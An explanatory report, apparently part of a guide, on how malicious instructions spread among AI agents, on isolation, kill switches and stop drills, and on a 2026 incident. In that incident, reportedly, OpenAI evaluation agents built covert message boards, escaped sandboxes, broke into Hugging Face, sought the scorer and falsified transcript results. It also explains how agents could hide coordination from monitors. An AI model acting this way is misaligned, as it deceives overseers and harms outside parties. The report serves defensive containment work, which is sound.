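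A malicious instruction can spread between agents that never message each other, through the documents they read and write. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated users who asked their personal assistants to read and write ordinary documents, and the assistants could not contact one another. Starting from three infected documents among 30 assistants, the instruction reached 60–80% of the assistants with the most resistant of four models and 90–100% with the two most susceptible. Assistants infected early each infected an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others.

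Just over half of the infected assistants did not spread the infection, while the most prolific fifth caused 69% of transmissions. One document kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps. Clearing an assistant's memory did not end an outbreak, because the assistant could pick up the instruction again from the next infected document.

In most of these experiments, researchers refined the instructions until they spread well, so the rates are weak evidence of how often an outbreak would begin by accident. Papadopoulos and colleagues looked for natural examples on Moltbook, a social network for agents, and found several attempts but no evidence of very successful spread. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that a rare fault could still matter because agents that take over the work may continue it. Agents took a prohibited action in 0–5% of cases on ordinary tasks, but in 40–95% of cases when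 they resumed work that another agent had apparently begun and the prohibited action was ready to carry out. The study used only 20 scenarios for each model and covered only one handoff.

### Four ways to cut the links

To quarantine a worker, the shop blocks its outgoing messages and shared writes, then its incoming ones, while keeping its memory for investigators. The shop should also check or quarantine the worker's recent contacts. If worker 7 wrote a note that four others read, this includes all four. *INFA-Guard* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that agents that have already adopted false information keep spreading it after a defense cuts off the source. In one set of tests, attacks through tools succeeded 67.5% of the time without a defense. A defense that looked only for the original attackers reduced this to 13.1%. One that replaced the attackers and also corrected the replies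 of the agents they had misled reduced it to 2.1%. The two defenses differed in other ways, so dealing with the misled agents may not explain the whole gap.

When staff don't know which workers are infected, they can split the network into groups. With four groups of five, an instruction that starts in one group can reach at most five workers, however persuasive it is, and those workers can pay out at most $1,000 a minute instead of $4,000. The shop needs to prepare the groups in advance, with a separate policy file and task queue for each, because a single orchestrator serving all four would reconnect them.

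Papadopoulos and colleagues tested a narrower version in a team of six coding agents. When the infected agent could reach only one other agent, which could then contact the rest, far fewer agents adopted the instruction. The researchers had developed their instructions for a team in which all the agents could communicate with each other, so an attacker who planned for the restricted links might do better.

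Which links to cut first depends partly on the shape of the network. In *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), false claims spread least when agents formed a ring and most when a few hubs had many connections. *BlindGuard* (2025) describes a case in which a defense wrongly flagged the agent at the center of a star-shaped network, but cutting that agent's outgoing links still stopped the spread. However, *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) found no shape that was safest for every model. The riskiest shape was a star for one model and a network linking every agent to every other for another. Cutting off a hub is a reasonable first move in an emergency, but operators should test their own network before relying on a particular layout.

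A less disruptive option is to allow only messages in a fixed format. Workers could send one another an order number, an amount and one of 16 reason codes, and a simple program would reject anything else. A worker then couldn't send a paragraph telling the next worker to ignore the scan rule. A correctly formatted message can still be false, so the shop has to verify any approval a worker reports.

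Agents that deliberately cooperate could also use the codes as a cipher. Each choice among 16 codes carries 4 bits, so a worker that sends five messages a minute could pass on about 150 characters an hour, enough for a web address or a password. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues warn that hidden coordination can be indistinguishable from normal traffic even when a monitor sees every message. A fixed format therefore offers little protection against collusion, although it is a strong barrier to instructions that spread as ordinary text.

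Finally, the shop can make shared storage read-only, so that workers can still consult the policy file but can't change it. If the file is already corrupted, removing write access preserves the bad instruction, so staff should compare the file with an approved copy and restore that copy before workers read it again. Workers that still have to record refunds can write to separate folders, and an ordinary program can copy the order number and amount from there into the shop's records.

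### What isolation can break

*Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) notes that communication can give an agent evidence it would not have found alone, but also allows one agent's failure to affect others. It cites research in which networks with a moderate number of links suppressed errors while preserving useful information. During an incident, the operator may have to leave fewer links than that and accept the loss of some useful information.

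Separated groups of agents can act on conflicting information. For example, if a shop's customer files the same claim twice, two groups with separate copies of the order records may each pay it. The shop can avoid this by assigning each order to one group based on the last digit of the order number, and by having the payment service, which all the groups still use, reject a second refund on the same order. The groups may also have different versions of the shop's policy. When the shop reconnects them, a person should choose the correct version, because merging the files automatically could bring back a bad instruction.

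Isolation can also block safety messages. If worker 3 discovers that a supplier's parcels contain empty boxes, its warning won't reach the other groups. A stop order sent through the ordinary message service may not arrive, so workers the operator thinks it has shut down may keep running. The platform therefore needs a separate control channel that carries orders to every agent and status reports back to the platform, but no messages between agents. Staff can check a warning and then pass it on through this channel.

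An agent that loses contact may keep following instructions that no longer apply. Suppose the shop recalls a kettle and tells its workers to refund every buyer without a scan. It cancels that instruction after an hour because fraudsters are exploiting it, but one group of five workers has lost its connection. If those workers approve every claim, they can pay out another $60,000 in the next hour.

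The remedy is to make loss of contact trigger a safe state. The control system could send the gateway a signal every 10 seconds for each worker, including the version number of the current orders. The gateway would refuse new payments from a worker if it received no valid signal for 60 seconds, or if the worker was using an older version. The disconnected group could then pay out about $1,000 instead of $60,000. The version number is needed because a connection can stay open while updates fail to arrive. The gateway has to enforce the rule itself, since a worker that never received the cancellation would keep requesting payments.

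Agents that do other work would switch to the safe state listed for them in the inventory. As with leases, a shorter time limit reduces the loss but causes more stoppages when the connection is unreliable.

Reconnecting agents can restart an outbreak. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the spread sometimes paused for more than 20 time steps and then resumed because infected documents were still in circulation. The shop should clean all the agents and files before it reconnects any agents, then add one group at a time. An hour without new infections isn't enough evidence that the instruction is gone if some files that may contain it are opened only once a day.

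### Any shared writable service can become a channel

Two agents can communicate whenever one can change something that the other can observe, even if it isn't meant for messages. They could use notes on an order, the name of a file, a supplier's support tickets or a public wiki. METR (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of OpenAI's agents that were meant to be isolated communicated through an unsanctioned message board.

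Any list of links is therefore likely to be incomplete, so blocking known message channels one by one is a weak strategy. Starting with no shared write access and adding only what each job requires is more effective. For any shared service, the number of one-way links is roughly the number of agents that can write to it multiplied by the number that can read what they write. If all 20 workers can read and write notes on every order, the notes create 380 links. If each worker can see only the notes on its own orders, and one worker normally handles an order from start to finish, almost no links remain.

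The same reasoning applies to internet access. Limiting agents to a list of approved sites still leaves them connected if a site on the list accepts comments or file uploads, because every agent allowed to visit it can leave messages there for the others. Agents that only need to read a supplier's catalog could use a copy that an ordinary program downloads each night. The shop cannot control some links, such as an outside website on which two suppliers' agents exchange instructions.

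The shop should repeat its marker tests whenever it adds a tool or changes a permission. A failed transfer shows only that the tested route is closed, so payment limits and credentials should be tight enough to contain the damage if the workers find another.

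## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of 2026

On July 5, 2026, OpenAI took down an internal service that its agents had been using, without permission, to leave messages for one another. Three days later the agents were leaving messages on the rebuilt service, and by July 11 they had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI had restrictions, monitors and ways to stop agents, but none of these prevented the break-in.

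Two detailed accounts came out on August 26. One is a technical report by OpenAI, and the other is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

### From the first note to the break-in

Nearly all the agents in the attack were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can attack software. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string, called a flag. Each agent had its own sandbox without direct internet access, but it could install software through Artifactory, OpenAI's internal package store, which could download from the internet. The trouble with Artifactory had begun two months earlier, while OpenAI was training new models.

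| Date (UTC) | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent in training left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a missing file | No known response |
| May 26 | Agents reached the internet through Artifactory | Around this time, an internal team saw message board activity and forbidden internet access |
| June 26 | Agents gained administrator control of Artifactory | No response until the next day |
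| June 27 | Agents scanned OpenAI's research network | After an alert, on-call staff traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and let it continue |
| July 4 | Heavy agent traffic made Artifactory unavailable | Responders investigated the next day |
| July 5 | Agents lost access to Artifactory | OpenAI took it offline and revoked their credentials |
| July 7 | New ExploitGym runs began | OpenAI resumed its evaluations with a rebuilt Artifactory |
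| July 8 | Agents regained internet access and started a new message board | No known response |
| July 10 | An agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet and posted them on the board | No known response |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13 |
| July 19 | Agents took over part of OpenAI's research infrastructure | After an alert, OpenAI began stopping the runs |

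Agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, copied four private code repositories and obtained some private data. They went from controlling one server process to having administrator-level access to several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. On July 20, OpenAI connected its own agents to the attack, and it announced this the next day. It found no effect on its customers' data.

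### How separate agents became a group

Starting on July 7, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of ExploitGym agents, each meant to work alone. METR found that about 1,200 of them used the main message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and collaboration and did not plan to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, though OpenAI had reduced its safeguards for the test.

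Most of the tasks that agents discussed on the board may have had no solution. OpenAI found that 93% of them were among the 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other task. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to find the board and join in.

When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed the incident, it said the models had been trying to obtain the test's solutions. METR found that many had instead attacked Hugging Face to learn how their answers would be checked. Within hours of starting the board, agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They did not rely on this method because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected an automated scorer to check whether they had used the intended flaw. Among 100 agents that joined during the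 busiest hour, about 60 were mainly trying to understand or reach the scorer, and about 30 were mainly trying to find solutions or other agents' records. METR had an AI system classify these motives and did not check the results in detail.

OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check. The agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had already calculated, so the break-in did not help them pass.

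The agents divided the work among themselves. One agent handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for others. The agents also invented override rules, using words such as HOLD and VETO, which sometimes worked. When one agent asked for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first dropped it. In another case, an agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections before going ahead.

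Many agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. A few refused to take part, but more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack soon joined in. One gave its reasons as "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR searched the transcripts for agents that thought of warning a person and found between three and six, none of which did so. One noted that it had no user to notify.

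The last case suggests an easy improvement: designers should give agents a tool for reporting sandbox flaws. In Anthropic's Siren tests, such a tool was one of three measures that together nearly eliminated unauthorized use. OpenAI's agents might have used one, but most of them showed no interest in reporting anything, so designers should not count on agents to report each other.

### What OpenAI had in place

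| Control | In place | Missing from these evaluations | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability restrictions | Separate sandboxes; no direct internet access | Filters that block dangerous hacking requests; the instructions OpenAI gives its public products | Agents shared a credential and could write to a shared service |
| Watchdogs | Alerts about unusual network and account activity | Monitoring of written reasoning; automatic review of risky actions | Warnings in May and June did not lead to a stop |
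| Kill switches | Staff could end runs, revoke credentials and take services offline | Company-wide tools for stopping runs by agent or type of test | OpenAI cut one link and restarted; the later stop was slow and incomplete |

OpenAI deliberately left the hacking filters off because it couldn't measure how well a model attacks software if the model refused to try. This doesn't explain the other gaps, since a reviewer that blocked actions outside the sandbox would probably have barely changed the intended test. When OpenAI later ran its automatic reviewer on records from the incident, it flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record.

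OpenAI also found that the software and instructions in its public products could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. These safeguards are not enough by themselves. A 100-fold reduction would still have left seven of the 700 attackers, and a single agent found the Hugging Face credentials that the others used.

### The shared credential

Agents needed Artifactory only to download packages, but the shared credential OpenAI gave them also let them write files. The agents used this permission to build the first message board, without exploiting any flaw. In the refund shop, the equivalent mistake would be to let all the workers edit the policy file because they all have to read it.

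After the outage, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new runs and blocked the exploit that agents had used to become administrators. But the rebuilt service still accepted entries from agents without a credential, and by July 8 one agent had noticed this. METR observes that Artifactory was not designed to stop its users from communicating through it. Repeating a marker test between two sandboxes after the rebuild might have revealed the remaining channel, if the test had tried every kind of entry an agent could create.

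The network restriction had a similar gap. OpenAI had blocked direct connections from the sandboxes to the internet, but Artifactory had its own connection, and agents exploited previously unknown flaws to send requests through it. OpenAI could not have patched these flaws in advance, but it could have limited the damage by allowing Artifactory to contact only a short list of package sites, or by running the hacking tests with a fixed set of packages and no live connection.

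### Alarms that did not lead to a stop

OpenAI had at least three warnings before the attack on Hugging Face began: the internal team's observation in late May, about 46 days before the attack; the alert of June 27, 14 days before; and the investigation of July 5, six days before. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reported that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

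The June alert is the most instructive because the monitor detected the scan. Responders correctly traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as both a message board and a route into the network, but the on-call staff then advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. The technical report gives no reason for this advice. The staff may have mistaken a real problem for normal test behavior, since a hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking.

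A rule based on where an agent acts would have been clearer. Attacking the assigned target is part of the test, but an agent that scans the company's network has left the test, and staff should stop the agent without having to judge its intentions.

Responders had identified the message board on June 27, and another team had seen one in May. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response on July 5 did not know about the board or understand its importance. They treated the outage as the result of a compromised server, and rebuilding the server was a sensible response to that problem.

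OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of most of its internal coding agents and of many models in training. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company did not do so for these evaluations, even though they combined highly capable models with reduced safeguards. The reasoning would have been unusually informative because agents wrote openly about cheating and deceiving the scorer, and METR found no sign that they tried to disguise their reasoning.

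### Records that agents had altered

The agents expected a scorer to read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to falsify the transcripts and disguise what they had done. METR found false command results in at least 96 (about 7%) of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it examined. All the cases it noticed were small, obvious tests. It found no agent that had managed to rewrite earlier entries, but it could not rule out subtler changes, since a successful forgery would be hard to detect.

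OpenAI, however, reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Both statements could be true if the monitors read a different record from the one METR received, but this is not clear from either report. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

The cause of the disagreement matters more to a designer than the disagreement itself. A transcript is unreliable evidence if an agent can take control of the machine that produces part of it. The shop's gateway avoids this problem by recording each payment on a machine the workers can't reach. OpenAI's investigators could similarly compare transcripts with Artifactory's records, although by July 19 agents had administrator access to Artifactory too. That day the agents also read 956 stored passwords and keys, including credentials for the security monitoring tool.

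### Stopping the service but not the source

OpenAI responded on July 5 and 6 by cutting a link between agents. METR reports that the company also paused some evaluations and that the rebuild erased the existing messages. On July 7, OpenAI started new runs with the same research model. Its agents were back on the internet just after midnight, about three hours after the earliest run in METR's data.

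Erasing the board did not change what the model had learned. OpenAI had trained it during the weeks when agents were using the first board. A later review found that serious cases of unauthorized communication, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply over one of the training runs. Training had also rewarded agents for answers they got by probing systems outside their tasks. OpenAI thinks this training probably made the agents more likely to think of a message board when they encountered ExploitGym. If so, cleaning the shared service could only delay the next board, because every new agent would have learned the same behavior.

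The size of the restart made this worse. A cautious restart of the refund shop begins with one worker. OpenAI's new experiments involved tens of thousands of agents, many with enough budget to run for days. OpenAI could have checked whether the repair had worked with far fewer resources by running a few dozen agents on the hardest tasks and watching them closely for a day.

The attack on Hugging Face ended without a deliberate stop by OpenAI. At about 01:30 on July 12, many of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that METR's analysis had identified as the main coordinators. METR thinks an outside process probably ended them but does not know what it was, and OpenAI's list of key events has no entry for it. Activity then fell sharply. The next day, Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents by revoking the access they were using. Some of those agents attributed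 the resulting failures to an overloaded server and decided to wait.

OpenAI's own stop came a week later, more than five and a half hours after the alert that prompted it. The security tool raised the alert at 12:03 on July 19, and responders began ending ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In between, agents read the 956 passwords and keys and took over one of the machines their sandboxes ran on. A pause half an hour after the alert would have come about two hours before either event.

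The rest of the stop took 10 days:

- **July 20:** Responders blocked new ExploitGym runs, disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.
- **July 23:** Staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the research model and its close relatives.
- **July 25:** OpenAI ended all training and use of the model and of others derived from it.
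- **July 29:** Staff found another version from the same family still in use and shut it down.

An inventory of running models should have revealed that last version on the first day. The July 19 takeover also shows why stopping agents is not enough if their files remain. Agents from a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used them to regain administrator access.

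### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now requires monitoring of a model's written reasoning whenever it trains or evaluates a model that has access to tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour, and staff then have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false or pause the activity. OpenAI is also building tools to halt runs across the company by agent, workload or type of test. It is working on a system that would end an evaluation when nobody answers the page, as a step toward the fully automatic shutdown it ultimately wants.

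OpenAI also now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls, and it is adding decoys to catch agents that leave their assigned environment. New procedures specify who may stop a run and who may approve its restart. The company is training models to recognize broken tasks and stop safely, and to distrust instructions from unauthorized agents. In late August, its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold.

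OpenAI says its current monitor would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This claim is made in hindsight. The company improved its monitoring of these kinds of behavior during the investigation, and a monitor usually performs better on a case its designers have studied than on a new one. OpenAI did not publish a false alarm rate with the claim, so outsiders can't tell how many other pages staff would have received that week.

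How much the page would have helped also depends on when OpenAI counts the breach as starting. If it counts from 04:38 on July 11, when Hugging Face's systems first leaked secret data, the page would have arrived before an agent posted the Hugging Face credentials on July 10, and a prompt pause could have prevented the whole attack. If it counts from 16:07, when agents first ran a command on a Hugging Face server, the page might have come after the credentials were already on the board.

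A page would have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and staff who received a valid alert on June 27 let the run continue. The new rule would seem to require a pause in that case because the alert was genuine, but a responder who considers scanning normal in a hacking test might still call it a false alarm. OpenAI is defining which behavior must trigger escalation, including attempts to cross a boundary and unauthorized coordination between runs, and these definitions may matter more than the 30-minute limit.

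### Ordinary poor security or a new kind of failure?

Much of the case looks like ordinary poor security. OpenAI had many users share one credential, allowed write access where read access was enough, ignored an alert and restarted a system before it understood the fault. Saltzer and Schroeder's principles from 1975 cover the first two errors. OpenAI writes that groups of agents do not change the rules of security intrusions, and that least privilege, separation and strong authentication are as important as ever.

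Readers also have reason to be wary when a company calls its own lapse unprecedented, because an account that stresses its models' remarkable abilities is more flattering than one about a missed alert. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* reports that the security expert Marcus Hutchins described OpenAI's July announcement as publicity first and an admission of fault second.

*OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (Mowshowitz, 2026) makes the opposite criticism, that OpenAI wrongly treats the problem as mostly prosaic. OpenAI has moved toward Mowshowitz's view. According to its *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company first understood the incident mainly as a security issue and later concluded that models had resorted to misaligned strategies on hard tasks.

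The argument that the incident was something new depends on how the agents interacted. Nobody told them to cooperate or to attack anyone outside the test. Suppose each of 1,200 isolated agents has a 0.1% chance of finding a way onto the internet. There is about a 70% chance that at least one succeeds, but on average only one or two get out. If the agents share a board, one success can let out all 1,200. A safety test that examines one agent at a time would miss most of that risk.

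Poor security explains how the agents got out, but not fully why they rebuilt the board so quickly after OpenAI erased it. A habit learned in training is a plausible explanation, and the involvement of GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that the behavior was not confined to one unusual prototype. But the July agents had the same motive as the earlier ones and nearly the same opportunity, so they might have rediscovered the idea without a learned habit.

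Running the research model again in a properly isolated environment would help settle the question. If its agents still searched for hidden channels far more often than other models' agents do, better network security would contain the problem without removing its source. But OpenAI has cut off access to the model, and neither METR nor OpenAI's own researchers could query it during the investigation.

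Operators can act without knowing the answer. Ordinary measures would probably have prevented this break-in, and any one of several might have been enough. But the incident gives operators a reason to treat a model as part of the fault. When agents misuse a shared service, an operator who repairs the service and restarts the same model at full scale is assuming that only the service was at fault.

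### Limits of the outside investigation

The METR and Redwood investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. The company limited their study to the period from June 26 to July 13, and nearly all their data came from July 7 or later. The agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the damage and the quality of the company's response. The figures for agents and messages therefore have independent support, but the accounts of the May sighting, the June alert and the slow stop on July 19 come almost entirely from OpenAI.

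For their first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI later estimated covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. On the third visit they received a much fuller set, covering a little over 90% of the activity on the main board, and only then discovered that agents had successfully falsified command results. If the investigation had ended after the second visit, it would have missed this finding, which is among the most important for anyone who designs monitors.

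The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators delegated much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes that took time to notice and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. METR found no case of deliberate deception but was not confident that it would have detected one.

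OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes a removal. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 in free computing credits. It acknowledges that it made some drafting decisions out of concern that companies might stop inviting outside investigators, but it stands by its findings.

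As Platformer points out, US rules did not require OpenAI to publish so much detail, and the company gave the researchers access voluntarily. On July 28, the day before it agreed on the terms of this investigation, METR had called for deeper investigations of such incidents. According to The Decoder, these would include searching training data for similar behavior and removing parts of the data to see whether the behavior disappears.

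## Testing the controls, and what records from operation show

On July 19, 2026, OpenAI's responders began ending runs more than five and a half hours after the alert. An operator can measure a delay like that in advance with a stop drill, in which staff cause a fault on purpose and then stop the agents. Drills cover only the faults someone thinks to try, so designers also need evidence from systems in real use. Operators of AI agents have published little such evidence, but automated trading has a longer record.

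### Running a stop drill

The shop should run most of its drills on a copy of the refund system. The copy needs the same gateway, harness, permissions and models as the real one, but its payment service should record refunds without sending money. The copy should also be as busy as the real system, because a stop that works on three idle workers may fail on 20 with full queues and retries waiting.

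1. One person chooses a fault and a time without telling the staff on duty.
2. That person causes the fault while the agents are working.
3. The staff respond with their usual alarms and procedures.
4. Afterwards, they work out what happened from the payment service's log, not from the agents' reports.
5. They remove the fault and the test data, and check that both are gone.

Test data left in use after an exercise can cause financial losses. In October 2011 Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, used test data in a weekend disaster-recovery exercise. One trading desk was still using the data to generate prices when the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*.

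Engineers call the second step fault injection. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that many communication faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for. Netflix made the method well known with its Simian Army, a set of programs that caused failures in its live service to check that the rest of it kept working. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) applies the same method to language-model agents.

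| Fault | How to cause it | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Dead orchestrator | End its program while workers have claims queued | The workers' payment leases expire within 60 seconds |
| Silent monitor | Let the monitor run but block its verdicts | The gateway holds refunds that have no parcel scan |
| Delayed revocation | Make the payment service wait two minutes before canceling keys | The freeze at the gateway stops payments in the meantime |
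| Lost stop signal | Block the signal to three workers | The platform lists the three and ends their programs |
| Interrupted payment | End a worker's program just after it sends a refund | The repair program marks the order, and nobody pays it twice |
| Harmful action | Submit a false claim that the workers are likely to approve | The monitor holds the refund and a reviewer rejects it |

Faults that come and go are easy to miss. If the payment service fails to cancel one key in five, a drill that revokes a single key will miss the fault 80% of the time, while one that revokes all 20 will miss it only about 1% of the time. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) distinguishes permanent, temporary and intermittent faults. It bases its mix of faults on incidents from 1,774 code repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools.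 These incidents are a good guide to ordinary breakdowns but probably a poor one to agents that look for a way around a control, so the shop has to invent some of its own tests.

Running the same work without the fault also helps. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) describes 275 test runs on five agent systems, with ten types of fault, including slow tools and bypassed safeguards. It matches faulty runs with fault-free runs on the same input. The shop could likewise process the same 1,000 claims with and without a fault. Because language models' output varies from run to run, the shop needs several fault-free runs to learn how much difference is normal. Those runs also show how often the controls stop agents that have done nothing wrong.

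Staff need to tell test faults from real ones. The software in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) marks each injected fault in the record of the step it affected. The shop should keep these marks where neither the workers nor the monitor can read them, because a monitor could score perfectly by looking for the marks, and an agent may behave differently if it recognizes a test.

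### Following a planted action to the end

The laboratory catch rates described earlier cover only the monitor, but stopping a harmful refund also depends on the software that sorts alarms and the people who review them. If the monitor flags 80% of planted refunds, the software passes on 80% of those, and reviewers reject 90% of the ones they see, together they stop only 58%, even though each looks adequate when tested alone.

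The shop should therefore submit its planted claims the way a customer would, some at night and some at the busiest hour, and follow each one to the end. As with the errors planted for reviewers, the shop must block the payments, and it should keep the list of planted orders where no agent or reviewer can read it.

For the most serious alerts, the test should continue until someone has ordered the stop. On June 27, OpenAI's staff answered a valid alert but let the run continue. They would have passed a test that ended when someone answered the alert.

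### What to measure

| Measure | Definition | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | From the first harmful action to the first alarm about it | Payment log and alarm log |
| Time to last action | From the stop order to the last action by any affected agent | Logs of every service the agents can change |
| Orphaned agents left | Sub-agents still running after the deadline for the stop | The platform's list of running programs |
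| Damage done | Money paid wrongly, and records that need repair | Payment log and order records |
| Wrongful stops | Stops of healthy agents per month, and the work they delayed | Live operation and fault-free runs |

The shop should also time the gap between the alarm and the stop order, when people are deciding what to do. In a hypothetical drill, the tester corrupts the policy file and sends the workers only claims they should refuse, so every payment is wrong. The gateway freezes payments five seconds after the stop order, but one worker keeps paying for another 45 seconds using a second key that bypasses the gateway.

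| Stage | Duration | Wrong refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Fault to first alarm | 6 min 30 s | $26,000 |
| Alarm to stop order | 1 min 30 s | $6,000 |
| Stop order to last payment | 50 s | $483 |

A faster kill switch could save at most $483 here, while halving the detection time would save $13,000. The worker paid out only $150 with the second key, but if staff had not revoked that key, the worker could have gone on paying $200 a minute until somebody noticed.

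The average stopping time can hide the slowest stop, which matters most. If 19 stops take 10 seconds each and one takes 30 minutes, the average is only about 100 seconds, but the slow stop would cost $120,000 if all the workers were paying false claims. The shop should report the slowest stop and its cause alongside the average.

### What 60 clean drills prove

Suppose each drill fails independently with probability p. The chance that n drills all succeed is

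(1 − p)ⁿ

The chance of getting through 60 drills without a failure falls to 5% when p, the chance that the stop fails in any one drill, is about 4.9%. After 60 drills without a failure, the shop can therefore be 95% confident that the stop fails less than about 5% of the time. The 3/n rule used earlier for proposed refunds gives the same answer.

| Drills without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible, at 95% confidence |
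|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single failure in 60 drills raises the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate to nearly 8%. A defect that causes one stop in 50 to fail has a 30% chance of going undetected in all 60 drills.

The limit applies only to the mix of faults in the drills. If the shop tries each of the six faults in the first table 10 times, the failure rate for any one of them could be as high as 26%. The 60 drills give no estimate for a seventh fault that nobody tried. The shop should decide how many times to repeat a drill based on how the fault behaves. A missing entry in the delegation graph will cause the same failure every time, so one drill is enough to find it, and the next drill should test something else. Many drills are needed to catch a signal that only sometimes gets lost.

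The drills also have to be independent and up to date. Sixty drills run in one afternoon with the same alert team are weak evidence of how the controls would work on a Sunday night. Successes from before a repair or a change of harness count for less, as with a worker's record on proposed refunds.

A software upgrade can break a stop without anyone noticing, for example by changing how sub-agents register so that the stop no longer finds them. Kelly (2026), in *AI Agent Kill Switches*, compares an unused kill switch to a backup that nobody has tried to restore. Kelly recommends relying where possible on stops that are in constant use during normal operation, such as a heartbeat signal that must continue for the agent to keep running.

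The shop could stop one live worker for two minutes every day, which would delay 10 refunds and cost $10. After 300 days without a failure, it would have spent $3,000 to show that single-worker stops fail less than 1% of the time. Stopping all 20 live workers for two minutes costs $200, so the shop could afford that once a month. It should use the copy for drills in which a failed stop would do harm, such as a delayed revocation during a simulated fraud.

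### Can organizations stop their agents?

Published drill results for working systems of AI agents are scarce. Hemingway tested stop flags and spending limits on a simulated agent whose only tool waits 0.2 seconds and returns a made-up result. This test can show whether the stopping logic works, but not whether a real group of agents that hold credentials and have payments in progress would stop.

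*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) reviewed public information about 30 prominent agents and found that 20 had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four agents that act autonomously had no documented way to stop them: Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. On some business platforms, the only options were to stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment. Because the review relied on public information, it may have missed undocumented controls, and it doesn't show whether the documented ones work.

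Surveys have asked organizations about these controls, but most of the sponsors sell related products or services. ISACA (2026), a professional association, offers courses and credentials in AI auditing and security. Kiteworks, which published the *2026 Data Security and Compliance Risk Report* (2026), sells data-security software. American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* (2026) covers a survey by Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software to banks. *The 35% Problem* (Wondrasek, 2026) cites a survey by Writer, which sells AI agents to businesses, and Kelly cites one by Cybersecurity Insiders and Saviynt, which sells access-control software.

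| Survey | Respondents | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISACA | More than 3,400 audit, security and IT professionals | How quickly could you halt an AI system after a security incident? | 56% did not know, 32% said within an hour, 7% said longer |
| Kiteworks | 459 security, compliance and IT professionals | Has your organization deployed an AI kill switch? | 30% in one part of the report, 21% in another |
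| Wolters Kluwer | 230 US bankers | In which area of AI risk is your bank least prepared? | 34% chose kill-switch protocols |
| Writer | Businesses | Could you shut down a rogue agent? | 35% could not |
| Saviynt and Cybersecurity Insiders | Security leaders | Are you confident you could contain a compromised agent? | 5% were |

The table paraphrases the questions, and small differences between them matter. ISACA asked about AI systems in general, not agents. Its 56% measures what respondents know, and an auditor may not know how fast the engineers can act. Of those who gave a time, about four in five said within an hour, but nobody tested whether they were right.

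In ISACA's *The AI Security Gap* (2026), only 12% of respondents said their organization had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI and tested it regularly. Another ISACA release, *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026), reports that 39% did not know whether such a process existed.

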